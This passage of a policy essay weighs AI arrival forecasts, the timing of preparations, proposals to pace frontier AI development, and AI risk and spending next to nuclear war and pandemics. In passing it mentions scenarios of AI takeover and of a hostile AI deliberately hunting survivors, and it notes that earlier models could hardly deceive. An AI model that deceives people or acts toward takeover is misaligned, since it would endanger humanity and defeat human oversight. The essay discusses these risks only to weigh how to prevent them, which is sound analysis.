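Earlier forecasts gave such acceleration low odds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that progress would triple in speed in the next few years, so that two years would match the progress of 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR's doubling is less than a tripling and concerns one company, but it is close enough to suggest that 8% was too low.

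### How well forecasters have done so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but forecasters have also made many shorter-term predictions about test scores and revenue. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared these predictions, including his own, with what happened over the previous eighteen months.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
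|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
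| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which AI Impacts released in 2026. The question concerned problems as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The researchers' median date was about 28 years too late, on a question within their own field. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution to such a problem by the end of 2027, although his forecasts on the two benchmarks had been more optimistic than most.

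According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and he suggests that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. This is some reason not to dismiss company leaders' forecasts as salesmanship, although being roughly right about the next eighteen months doesn't make them reliable about the next ten years.

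Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he based his forecasts on a rate between the old trend and the new one instead of following the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by equal amounts. Early in a steep rise, going from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one much sooner than one would expect.

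*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most dramatic of the scenarios, underestimated AI companies' revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then. Overall, however, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, by the AI Futures Project's own grading. At that pace, something it placed twenty months after publication would take 22 to 29 months. The forecasters chose 2027 for the title because they thought it the most likely year, and their median estimates were somewhat later, though people often treated the title as a firm prediction.

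AI Digest's forecasters did better on benchmarks. They predicted the 2025 scores about right, but underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes that survey as a way to track the worldview behind *AI 2027*, so it is unsurprising that its forecasters expected faster progress than respondents to more general surveys. Their success gives some support to their 2030 date for human-level AI, but it is only one year of evidence.

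Todd's scorecard probably somewhat exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. He compiled it in October 2026, when many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. For those, he could already identify the ones AI had exceeded, but not the ones it would fail to reach. The benchmark errors are also not independent, because a single unexpected acceleration could have caused most of them. Still, neither point accounts for a score that came three years earlier than forecast, or a mathematical result that came 28 years earlier.

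The expert panel that gave 2050 as its median belongs to the group that underestimated recent progress, which suggests that today's longer forecasts are too slow as well. Over nine months, the panel's average rating of AI's likely importance in 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. But Todd notes that most of the same forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and that prediction is closer to the question of replacement.

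### From benchmarks to jobs

Sceptics can accept every result in Todd's table and still deny that AI will soon replace people. Developers train AI partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. This works very well when a computer can check the answer, as with a program or a proof, but much less well when success is vague or takes years to appear, as with choosing a research direction or managing a school.

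METR's tests give this argument some support. Its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of the longest tasks that AI can usually complete, judged by how long they take people. That length has recently doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models had to design new tests for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised and called for much more work of this kind.

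These results bear directly on the AI Futures Project's date, since designing a good test is part of an AI researcher's job. They don't show that AI lacks judgment altogether. In the median run of the project's model that fits METR's findings, AI's research taste already matched an ordinary human researcher's in September 2026, although this was inferred from the speed of progress, not measured directly.

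AI's recent results in mathematics are ambiguous evidence about how soon it could replace people. Todd had expected new insights to be much harder for AI than difficult exercises with known answers, and in mathematics he was wrong. This weakens the argument that originality would be the obstacle. But proofs can be checked, so these results don't show how well AI will do at work that nobody knows how to grade.

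Evidence from ordinary occupations suggests that AI is improving steadily at many kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 judgments by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. In the spring of 2024, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the autumn of 2025, it succeeded more than 70% of the time. If the trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks with 88–97% success by 2030.

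Those figures are for "minimally sufficient" work, and a job is more than a list of separate tasks. If a project needs twenty steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish the project without an error only about 36% of the time. Someone has to find the mistakes in the rest. An AI that can correct itself would do better, but employers could still need people for years even if AI has a high success rate on single tasks.

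People at AI companies may also be judging from unusual experience. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that most of Anthropic's employees think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of American workers think the same about their own jobs. Anthropic's employees have seen stronger models than the public has, and their work suits AI well. On suitable tasks, 59% of them said AI cuts the time needed to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. Both groups could be right about their own jobs. If so, AI researchers would be among the first people AI could replace, and their experience would be a bad guide to when it could replace everyone else.

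Most of these forecasts leave out physical work. Of the recent surveys, only AI Impacts' questions about every task and every occupation cover nurses, electricians and farm workers, and the answers date from 2023. A year later, a similar group of researchers expected AI to first solve a major mathematical problem in the 2050s.

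## Whether work done now is worth more than work done later

Whether a measure should start now depends on how long it takes, how much people will learn while they wait, and whether they can still fix the problem if they start too late. Even a perfect forecast of when human-replacing AI will arrive would not be enough to show that preparation should start this year. Suppose a government knew that it would arrive in 2050, and that setting up a new regulator would take three years. The government could start in 2047, when it would know what kind of machines the regulator had to deal with, and spend the money on something else until then.

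### Nearsightedness and the reasons to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared people's view of distant dangers to nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it. Ord imagined a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have solved it anyway. Ord didn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thought she could have achieved more by doing the same work later.

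He also saw four reasons to start early, which apply mainly to particular kinds of work:

- *Course setting* means working out what to aim for. A movement that trains specialists to fight the wrong danger loses more the longer it carries on.
- *Self-improvement* includes education and better organisation. Someone who takes a degree at 20 has more years to use it than someone who takes it at 50.
- *Growth* increases the work that people can do later. Ord thought an hour spent on recruiting supporters early on could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.
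- *Serial depth* matters when one stage has to finish before the next begins, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

Ord thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended focusing on course setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade", and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract other academics to the field.

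That decade ended in 2024. When Ord wrote, expert surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and researchers had nothing much like it to study. Both conditions have since changed, so his reasoning now supports far more direct research than it did then. Nearsightedness is still a good reason to put off work that depends on details nobody knows, such as the exact wording of property law for asteroids.

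### Why an early arrival deserves extra attention

Uncertainty about when AI will arrive is another reason to do direct work early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that if AI arrives late, many people will have had a chance to work on its risks, but if it arrives soon, only those working now will. Extra work usually helps less when people have already done a great deal. An hour's work aimed at an early arrival may therefore be worth more than an hour aimed at a late one, even if the early arrival is less likely.

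To estimate the size of this effect, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done on it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher is ten times as useful in the smaller field. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using the median estimates of a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

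value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on later AI = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The 0.22 means an early arrival seemed about a fifth as likely as a later one. The 1.5 allows for nearsightedness, because people have a better idea of what would help if AI comes soon. The 10 means the problem of later AI would receive ten times as much work before anyone needed the answer.

This calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much other people do later, although early researchers often attract more. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried the opposite extreme, in which both fields grow exponentially and 1% more work today means 1% more at every later date. The comparison then depends on how likely each arrival is and how much work each problem has already had, but not on the time left before the deadline. His colleagues' median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much work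 as earlier AI. This gives a ratio of 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work aimed at later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at earlier AI.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two results and warned against taking either at face value. Only five to eight people had estimated each factor, and they disagreed widely. In the first calculation, using the lowest estimate of every factor makes work on early AI about an eighth as valuable as work on later AI, while using the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable.

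Forecasts have also changed since 2015. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel implies roughly a 33% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 47% chance between then and 2100, so the 0.22 becomes 0.7. With everything else unchanged, the two ratios would rise to about 10 and 2, both favouring work aimed at an early arrival. But many safety researchers now study existing models, so later AI may no longer have received more attention than early AI. If both have received equal work so far, the version with exponential growth gives 0.7, slightly in favour of work on later AI.

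The best AI arrival date to plan for also depends on whether someone contributes work or money. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve the most if AI is two to ten years away. People who do the work themselves have the most influence at the short end of that range, and donors at the long end.

### The value of waiting

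In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a general economic account of when waiting is worthwhile, as did Claude Henry. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of a forest that someone could clear for farming.

Suppose clearing the forest now would produce farmland worth $100 million. Left standing, the forest is worth $150 million if it contains valuable genetic information and $10 million if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. If the owner had to decide now, she would do better to clear it, because the forest is worth $80 million on average. But if she can wait and find out, she can keep the forest if it proves valuable and otherwise clear it late for $90 million, having missed some harvests. Waiting gives her $120 million on average, so the value of waiting is the $20 million she gains over clearing the forest at once.

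Money spent on preparing for AI can be hard to recover. If a government trains a thousand specialists in a type of AI that developers then abandon, it can't get the money back. That gives it some reason to wait, provided it will learn something useful in the meantime. But the value of waiting can be small in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests, which are also hard to recover once cleared, where the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

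The same reasoning favours acting early when the harm from waiting can't be undone. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, considered pollution that may be about to ruin a lake. If a town controls the pollution and then learns that the lake was never in danger, it can stop paying for the controls. If it waits and the trout die out, a less desirable fish may replace them, and the trout may never recover even if the water is cleaned. Acting early keeps both choices open, so the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for it.

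The OECD says climate change involves both kinds of irreversible loss, and AI does too. A government can't recover money it spends too early, and a country may be unable to remove a dictator who has an automated army. Like the controls on the lake, an emergency plan costs little and officials can drop it. A new agency with thousands of staff is harder to close, so there is more reason to wait until its purpose is clear before creating it.

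The value of early work also depends on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that knowledge about the lake would arrive whether or not the town acted. Some knowledge about AI arrives that way, since companies keep releasing stronger models. But officials won't learn how to check a foreign data centre's compliance with a treaty until someone tries it, and the first attempts will probably go badly.

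### A rule for when to start

A simple rule combines these considerations. Suppose a government could start a preparation with a lead time of L years either now or d years from now.

- If AI arrives within L years, the preparation is too late either way.
- If AI arrives after L + d years, the preparation is ready either way.
- If AI arrives between those dates, the preparation is ready only if the government starts now.

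Let B be the value of having the preparation ready when AI arrives, and C the extra cost of starting early. C includes work that officials waste because they don't yet know what they need, and the good the money could have done elsewhere in the meantime. The government should start now if:

B × P(AI arrives after L but before L + d) > C

Take an international inspection agency that needs 13 years to set up, and a government that is thinking of waiting 11 years. If it starts in 2026, the agency is ready in 2039. If it starts in 2037, the agency is ready in 2050. The expert panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The chance that AGI arrives between the two dates is therefore:

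0.8 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.20

Suppose the agency would cost $300 million to set up now but only $180 million in 2037, when officials will know what to inspect, so starting now costs $120 million more. If the agency would be worth $1 billion when AI arrives, starting now gains $200 million on average, and the government should start now. If the agency would be worth only $500 million, the average gain falls to $100 million, and the government should wait.

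Delaying the work by just one year seems to cost much less. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the eleven years, a one-year delay loses about 1.8% of the benefit, or $18 million for the billion-dollar agency. A year of careful study might easily save more than that. But a government that delays for this reason every year until 2037 will lose the whole $200 million.

The calculation is approximate because it uses forecasts of AGI, which could come years before human-replacing AI, and because multiplying the panel's median answers gives only a rough probability. The rule also treats a preparation as useless until it is complete, though a partly built agency might be better than none, and treats a complete one as equally valuable whenever AI arrives.

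The rule also depends on the government fixing the length of its delay in advance. If officials watched for warning signs and started as soon as they saw one, waiting would do less harm, but they would need to see the sign at least 13 years before the AI arrived. AI might also shorten the lead time, for instance by drafting the inspection manual in an afternoon, but it would probably do less to speed up the diplomacy.

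### If AI arrives in 2027

The shortest forecasts change which preparations are worth starting. If human-replacing AI arrives in 2027, a preparation that needs ten years will be too late even if it starts today, so starting now has no advantage over starting later. A measure that takes three months could still be ready in time, but only if the government starts almost at once.

However, few forecasters are certain about 2027. Suppose an official gives it a 30% chance and otherwise accepts the panel's figures. The chance that an early start on the inspection agency makes the difference then falls from 20% to 14%, which cuts the project's expected benefit by 30%. A good project can still be worth doing after a cut of that size.

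Short forecasts have a much larger effect on the case for starting quick measures early. Suppose the government could start a three-month measure now or in two years. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year before 2039, the panel's figures alone give only about a 3% chance that it arrives in the two years when an early start would matter. Adding the 30% chance that it arrives in 2027 raises this to about 32%. An official who takes the short forecasts seriously should hurry the quick measures but needn't abandon most of the slow ones.

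### Two attempts to act early

In case studies that MIRI published in 2015, Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, examined two well-known attempts to limit a dangerous technology.

The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. He didn't yet know which element would sustain one. After the discovery of fission in uranium at the end of 1938, he urged other physicists to withhold results that might help Germany. Several did, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris published his, and governments began to take the idea of a bomb seriously. Grace concluded that Szilárd's campaign for secrecy had probably slowed the German project. The delay may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

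Szilárd foresaw the danger more than a decade ahead, but his most effective work came after 1938, when he could see what the bomb would be made of. That fits Ord's view of nearsightedness. Szilárd's campaign also shows how hard it is to hold back a technology by voluntary agreement when one laboratory can break the agreement.

The Asilomar conference took place much closer in time to the danger it addressed. In 1974, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms called for a worldwide halt to the riskiest experiments. They met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions suited to the risk. Because the experiments were already possible, the conference is better evidence that scientists can act quickly than that they can act decades ahead, though people often cite it as an example of foresight. The halt held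 among a fairly small number of mostly academic laboratories, which had far less money at stake than AI companies have now.

### Buying time

When too little time is left for the most important preparations, the remaining option is to slow AI development. A two-year delay helps preparations that would otherwise have been ready up to two years late, but not those already finished or those that still need ten years when AI is a year away.

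In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their request resembles the case for protecting the lake, since the tools would let governments slow AI down without committing them to do so. But the tools take time to develop too, and may not be ready if the shortest forecasts are right.

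The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further that September. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe and told AI companies to agree on a framework immediately. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also favour pacing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Dario Amodei says he thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

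This is Ord's point about nearsightedness, applied to a slowdown. It is convincing about research on the models themselves, but people could have used the time for other things. Diplomats could have started negotiating without better models, and engineers could have started working out how to verify a slowdown. If governments had begun in 2023, they might already have some of the tools the employees asked for.

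In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under this plan, a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Gaining the one or two years Amodei hopes for would take roughly four to twelve such waits. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the essay also revealed a training delay at Anthropic.

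Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and that people would wait longer for its benefits. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and even a short slowdown could lead to similar deaths.

Competition is the most obvious practical obstacle to a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to the prisoners in that puzzle. A company that carries on can overtake rivals that slow down, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. Each company may therefore carry on even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown. Binding rules could solve this problem within one country, but rival countries have the same incentive and no government above them to enforce such rules.

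Other critics distrust the people calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. Responding to an earlier appeal from the company, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told *Scientific American* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". These are good reasons not to let Anthropic set the pace, but weaker reasons to oppose pacing by governments, especially if independent evaluators can see what every company is doing.

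Slowing down could also give the leading company more power. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic used its best model for advanced AI research while denying that use to others. If the company wanted to slow self-improvement, he argued, it should stop using the model for such research and let everyone else use it. Howard would rather open up self-improvement than slow it. His proposal would reduce Anthropic's advantage, but it might not slow progress for long, because a rival could use the model to build a better one.

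Some people who favour pacing think Amodei's plan is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying ahead so that other companies copy its safety practices. He argues that this encourages them to race as well, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

Forethought notes that a longer delay would give society more time to deal with the other problems AI brings, but authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future. The case for pacing is therefore strongest when the delay is shorter than the lead over those countries and people have specific work they can finish in that time.

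### Measures that suit every forecast

Ord now thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still wants a moratorium on superintelligence, a deal between the United States and China that each can verify, and a range of projects that would make sense whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. In his 2026 interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival is more neglected and easier to make concrete, and thought governments still gave that possibility too little attention. But he rejected the advice to work only on projects that produce results quickly.

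The table gives a rough judgment of how some preparations would fare on a short and a long forecast.

| Preparation | If AI arrives in 2027 | If AI arrives in the 2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for who decides what in an AI emergency | Useful if officials finish it within months | Useful if they keep it up to date |
| Independent evaluators inside AI companies | Can start at once | Will have years of experience |
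| AI tools that help officials make decisions | Existing tools may help a little | Better tools, and officials who know how to use them |
| Alignment research on current models | Likely to apply directly | May concern outdated designs, but trains researchers |
| New doctoral programmes in AI safety | Too late | Many more trained researchers |
| US–China agreement that each side can verify | Probably too late without pacing | Achievable if work starts early |

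The first four have some value on either forecast. An emergency plan is perhaps the most worthwhile, because it takes few resources to prepare and people make worse decisions when they have to hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations, as writing that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "filled with far more risks". If officials have already agreed who can order a data centre to shut down, they will have more time to decide whether to give the order.

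MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest building and testing AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, so that people are already using them widely when progress accelerates. They want officials and the public to learn about the likely problems in advance, because people who already understand a problem have less to learn in a crisis.

Flexible resources and general resilience are also useful whichever forecast is right. Ord pointed out in 2014 that money, supporters and political influence lose less of their value when a forecast is wrong, because people can redirect them. A government could set up a reserve fund for AI emergencies this year without knowing what it will have to buy.

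Governments can also make slow preparations useful before they are complete. A five-year course for AI inspectors could send students to work alongside evaluators in AI companies from the first year. If human-replacing AI arrived in 2028, these half-trained inspectors would already have practical experience, which would make them more useful than students who had only attended lectures.

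## How AI compares with war and pandemics in risk, spending and expected benefit

Money a government spends on training AI inspectors can't also buy vaccines or pay for arms control. Even if governments should start some preparation for AI now, they still have to decide how large a share of the budget it should get.

People who choose between causes usually apply three tests. *Scale* is the harm a danger would do, multiplied by its probability. *Neglectedness* is how little people spend on the danger for its size, and *tractability* is how much of the harm extra work would prevent. People have to combine the tests, because a danger can be enormous even if no amount of work would reduce it. Suppose a danger has an expected cost of $1 trillion, the world spends $1 billion a year against it, and 1% more spending would prevent one ten-thousandth of the harm. The extra 1% costs $10 million and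 prevents $100 million of harm, or $10 of harm for every dollar spent. If the world already spent $10 billion a year, the same 1% would cost $100 million, and each dollar would prevent only $1 of harm.

A useful fourth test is *urgency*, or how much a government loses by spending the money later. The chance of a flu pandemic is about the same every year, so delaying a vaccine factory by a year means losing roughly a year of protection. With AI, a year's delay could lose almost none or nearly all of a measure's benefit, depending on when the technology arrives and how long the measure takes to get ready.

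### Estimates of catastrophe side by side

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, within a hundred years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of mass death and of near-extinction. Hadshar and the institute wrote up the results on AI.

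The newest comparable figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed the institute's standing panel in May and June. Shulman and Thornley also quote 2025 forecasts from the website Metaculus in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. A dash in the table means these sources give no matching figure.

| Who and when | What counts | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemic |
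|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 4% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Experts on each danger, 2022 | The same | 12% | – | – | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Experts on each danger, 2022 | The same | 3% | 0.55% | – | – |
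| Metaculus, 2025 | Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | – | – | 7.6% | – |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Large nuclear war before 2070, whatever the death toll | – | 11% | – | – |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% | – | – | – |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% | – | – | – |

Whether AI ranks above nuclear war depends on how catastrophe is defined. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Dividing the second probability by the first for each risk implies that roughly 18% of AI catastrophes would end in near-extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones and 0.2% of natural pandemics.

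One explanation, from Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, is that some people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, and even the worst pandemic might not reach every isolated tribe, but a hostile AI could deliberately hunt survivors down. A government that mainly wants to prevent mass death has more reason to worry about nuclear war than one that mainly wants to prevent extinction.

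None of these sources gives a probability for a great-power war fought without nuclear weapons, and their figures for nuclear war are hard to reconcile. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century at 5%, fifty times his figure for an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a full-scale war at about 3% and consider this roughly in line with other published estimates. But they also cite an average estimate from experts and superforecasters of a 0.38% chance each year of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If that annual chance stayed constant, the chance over a century would be about 32%. Some of those wars might involve only a few weapons, but that seems unlikely to explain the tenfold gap between 3% and 32%.

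Estimates for AI depend just as much on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to civilisation in other ways. The experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years. The 2026 panel gave AI at most a 1% chance of causing the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030.

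The panel's answers also depended on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, which comes close to human-replacing AI. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow scenario and about two thirds in the rapid one. So whether these experts consider AI a bigger danger than all other catastrophic risks combined depends largely on when human-replacing AI will arrive, which is disputed.

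### Why experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament agreed most about nuclear war and least about AI. Hardly anyone changed their mind, although they spent months discussing the questions in teams and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

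Some of the disagreement was about whether advanced AI would be built at all. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement must have had other causes. Participants also argued about whether an AI could kill everyone. Sceptics said it would be hard to reach millions of people in remote places, while others listed bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means.

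The choice of participants may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in disasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another reason. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because forecasts about the distant future couldn't be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

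Short-term accuracy doesn't show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. That is a reason to distrust the superforecasters on when AI will arrive, but not on how deadly it will be.

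All such small estimates call for caution, because the wording of the question can change them greatly. When the organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested that.

### What the world spends

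No single source tracks spending on all three dangers, and the available figures count very different things. The AI totals below combine funding from the funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers. The figure for government spending on nuclear weapons comes from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The figure for philanthropic spending on nuclear issues is old and less reliable, and comes from *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting website. Think Global Health's *Avoiding Health Spending Panic and Neglect* gives the pandemic figure.

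| Danger | Amount | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | About $550 million in 2025, and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | Grants from the main funders of AI safety | Work that AI companies and governments pay for themselves |
| Nuclear war | $2.4 billion in fiscal year 2026 | The US government's nuclear nonproliferation programme | Diplomacy, the armed forces and other countries |
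| Nuclear war | $27 million in 2021 | Grants from private foundations | All government spending |
| Pandemics | $6.5 billion from 1990 to 2021, or about $200 million a year | Foreign aid for pandemic preparedness | What countries spend on their own preparedness |

AI safety is much less neglected than it was. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes Ord's estimate that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The 2025 total is at least eleven times as large, though it counts a few grants twice because some funders give to others on the list. The 2026 total includes a $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers biosecurity.

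Little of the American nonproliferation budget pays for arms control. In fiscal year 2024, nonproliferation and arms control received $212 million of the $2.6 billion total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Most of the rest went to securing dangerous material, detecting it and responding to nuclear terrorism. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs these programs, received $20.4 billion for nuclear weapons in 2026. If those weapons deter attack, that money also helps prevent war, which would make nuclear war the least neglected of the three dangers.

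Private money for nuclear issues has been shrinking for decades. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994 (Persbo and Seyle, *Reclaiming Relevance*, 2025). The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. When a new group of donors invited proposals, it received nearly 500 applications and could fund 12, for $5.44 million in total (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants*, 2026). Many of the rejected projects may have been weak, but probably not all of them were.

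Pandemic spending is the hardest to measure. The National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025) calls it "not well tracked" and recommends at least $15 billion a year in international finance. Total health aid fell by more than a fifth in 2025, to $39.1 billion, according to the Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) warns that the risk is growing faster than the investment.

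The most neglected danger therefore depends on whether we count foundation or government spending. Foundations now give far more to AI safety than to preventing nuclear war. Governments have run large nuclear and health programmes for decades and have only recently begun to spend on AI safety.

### The right total and the next dollar

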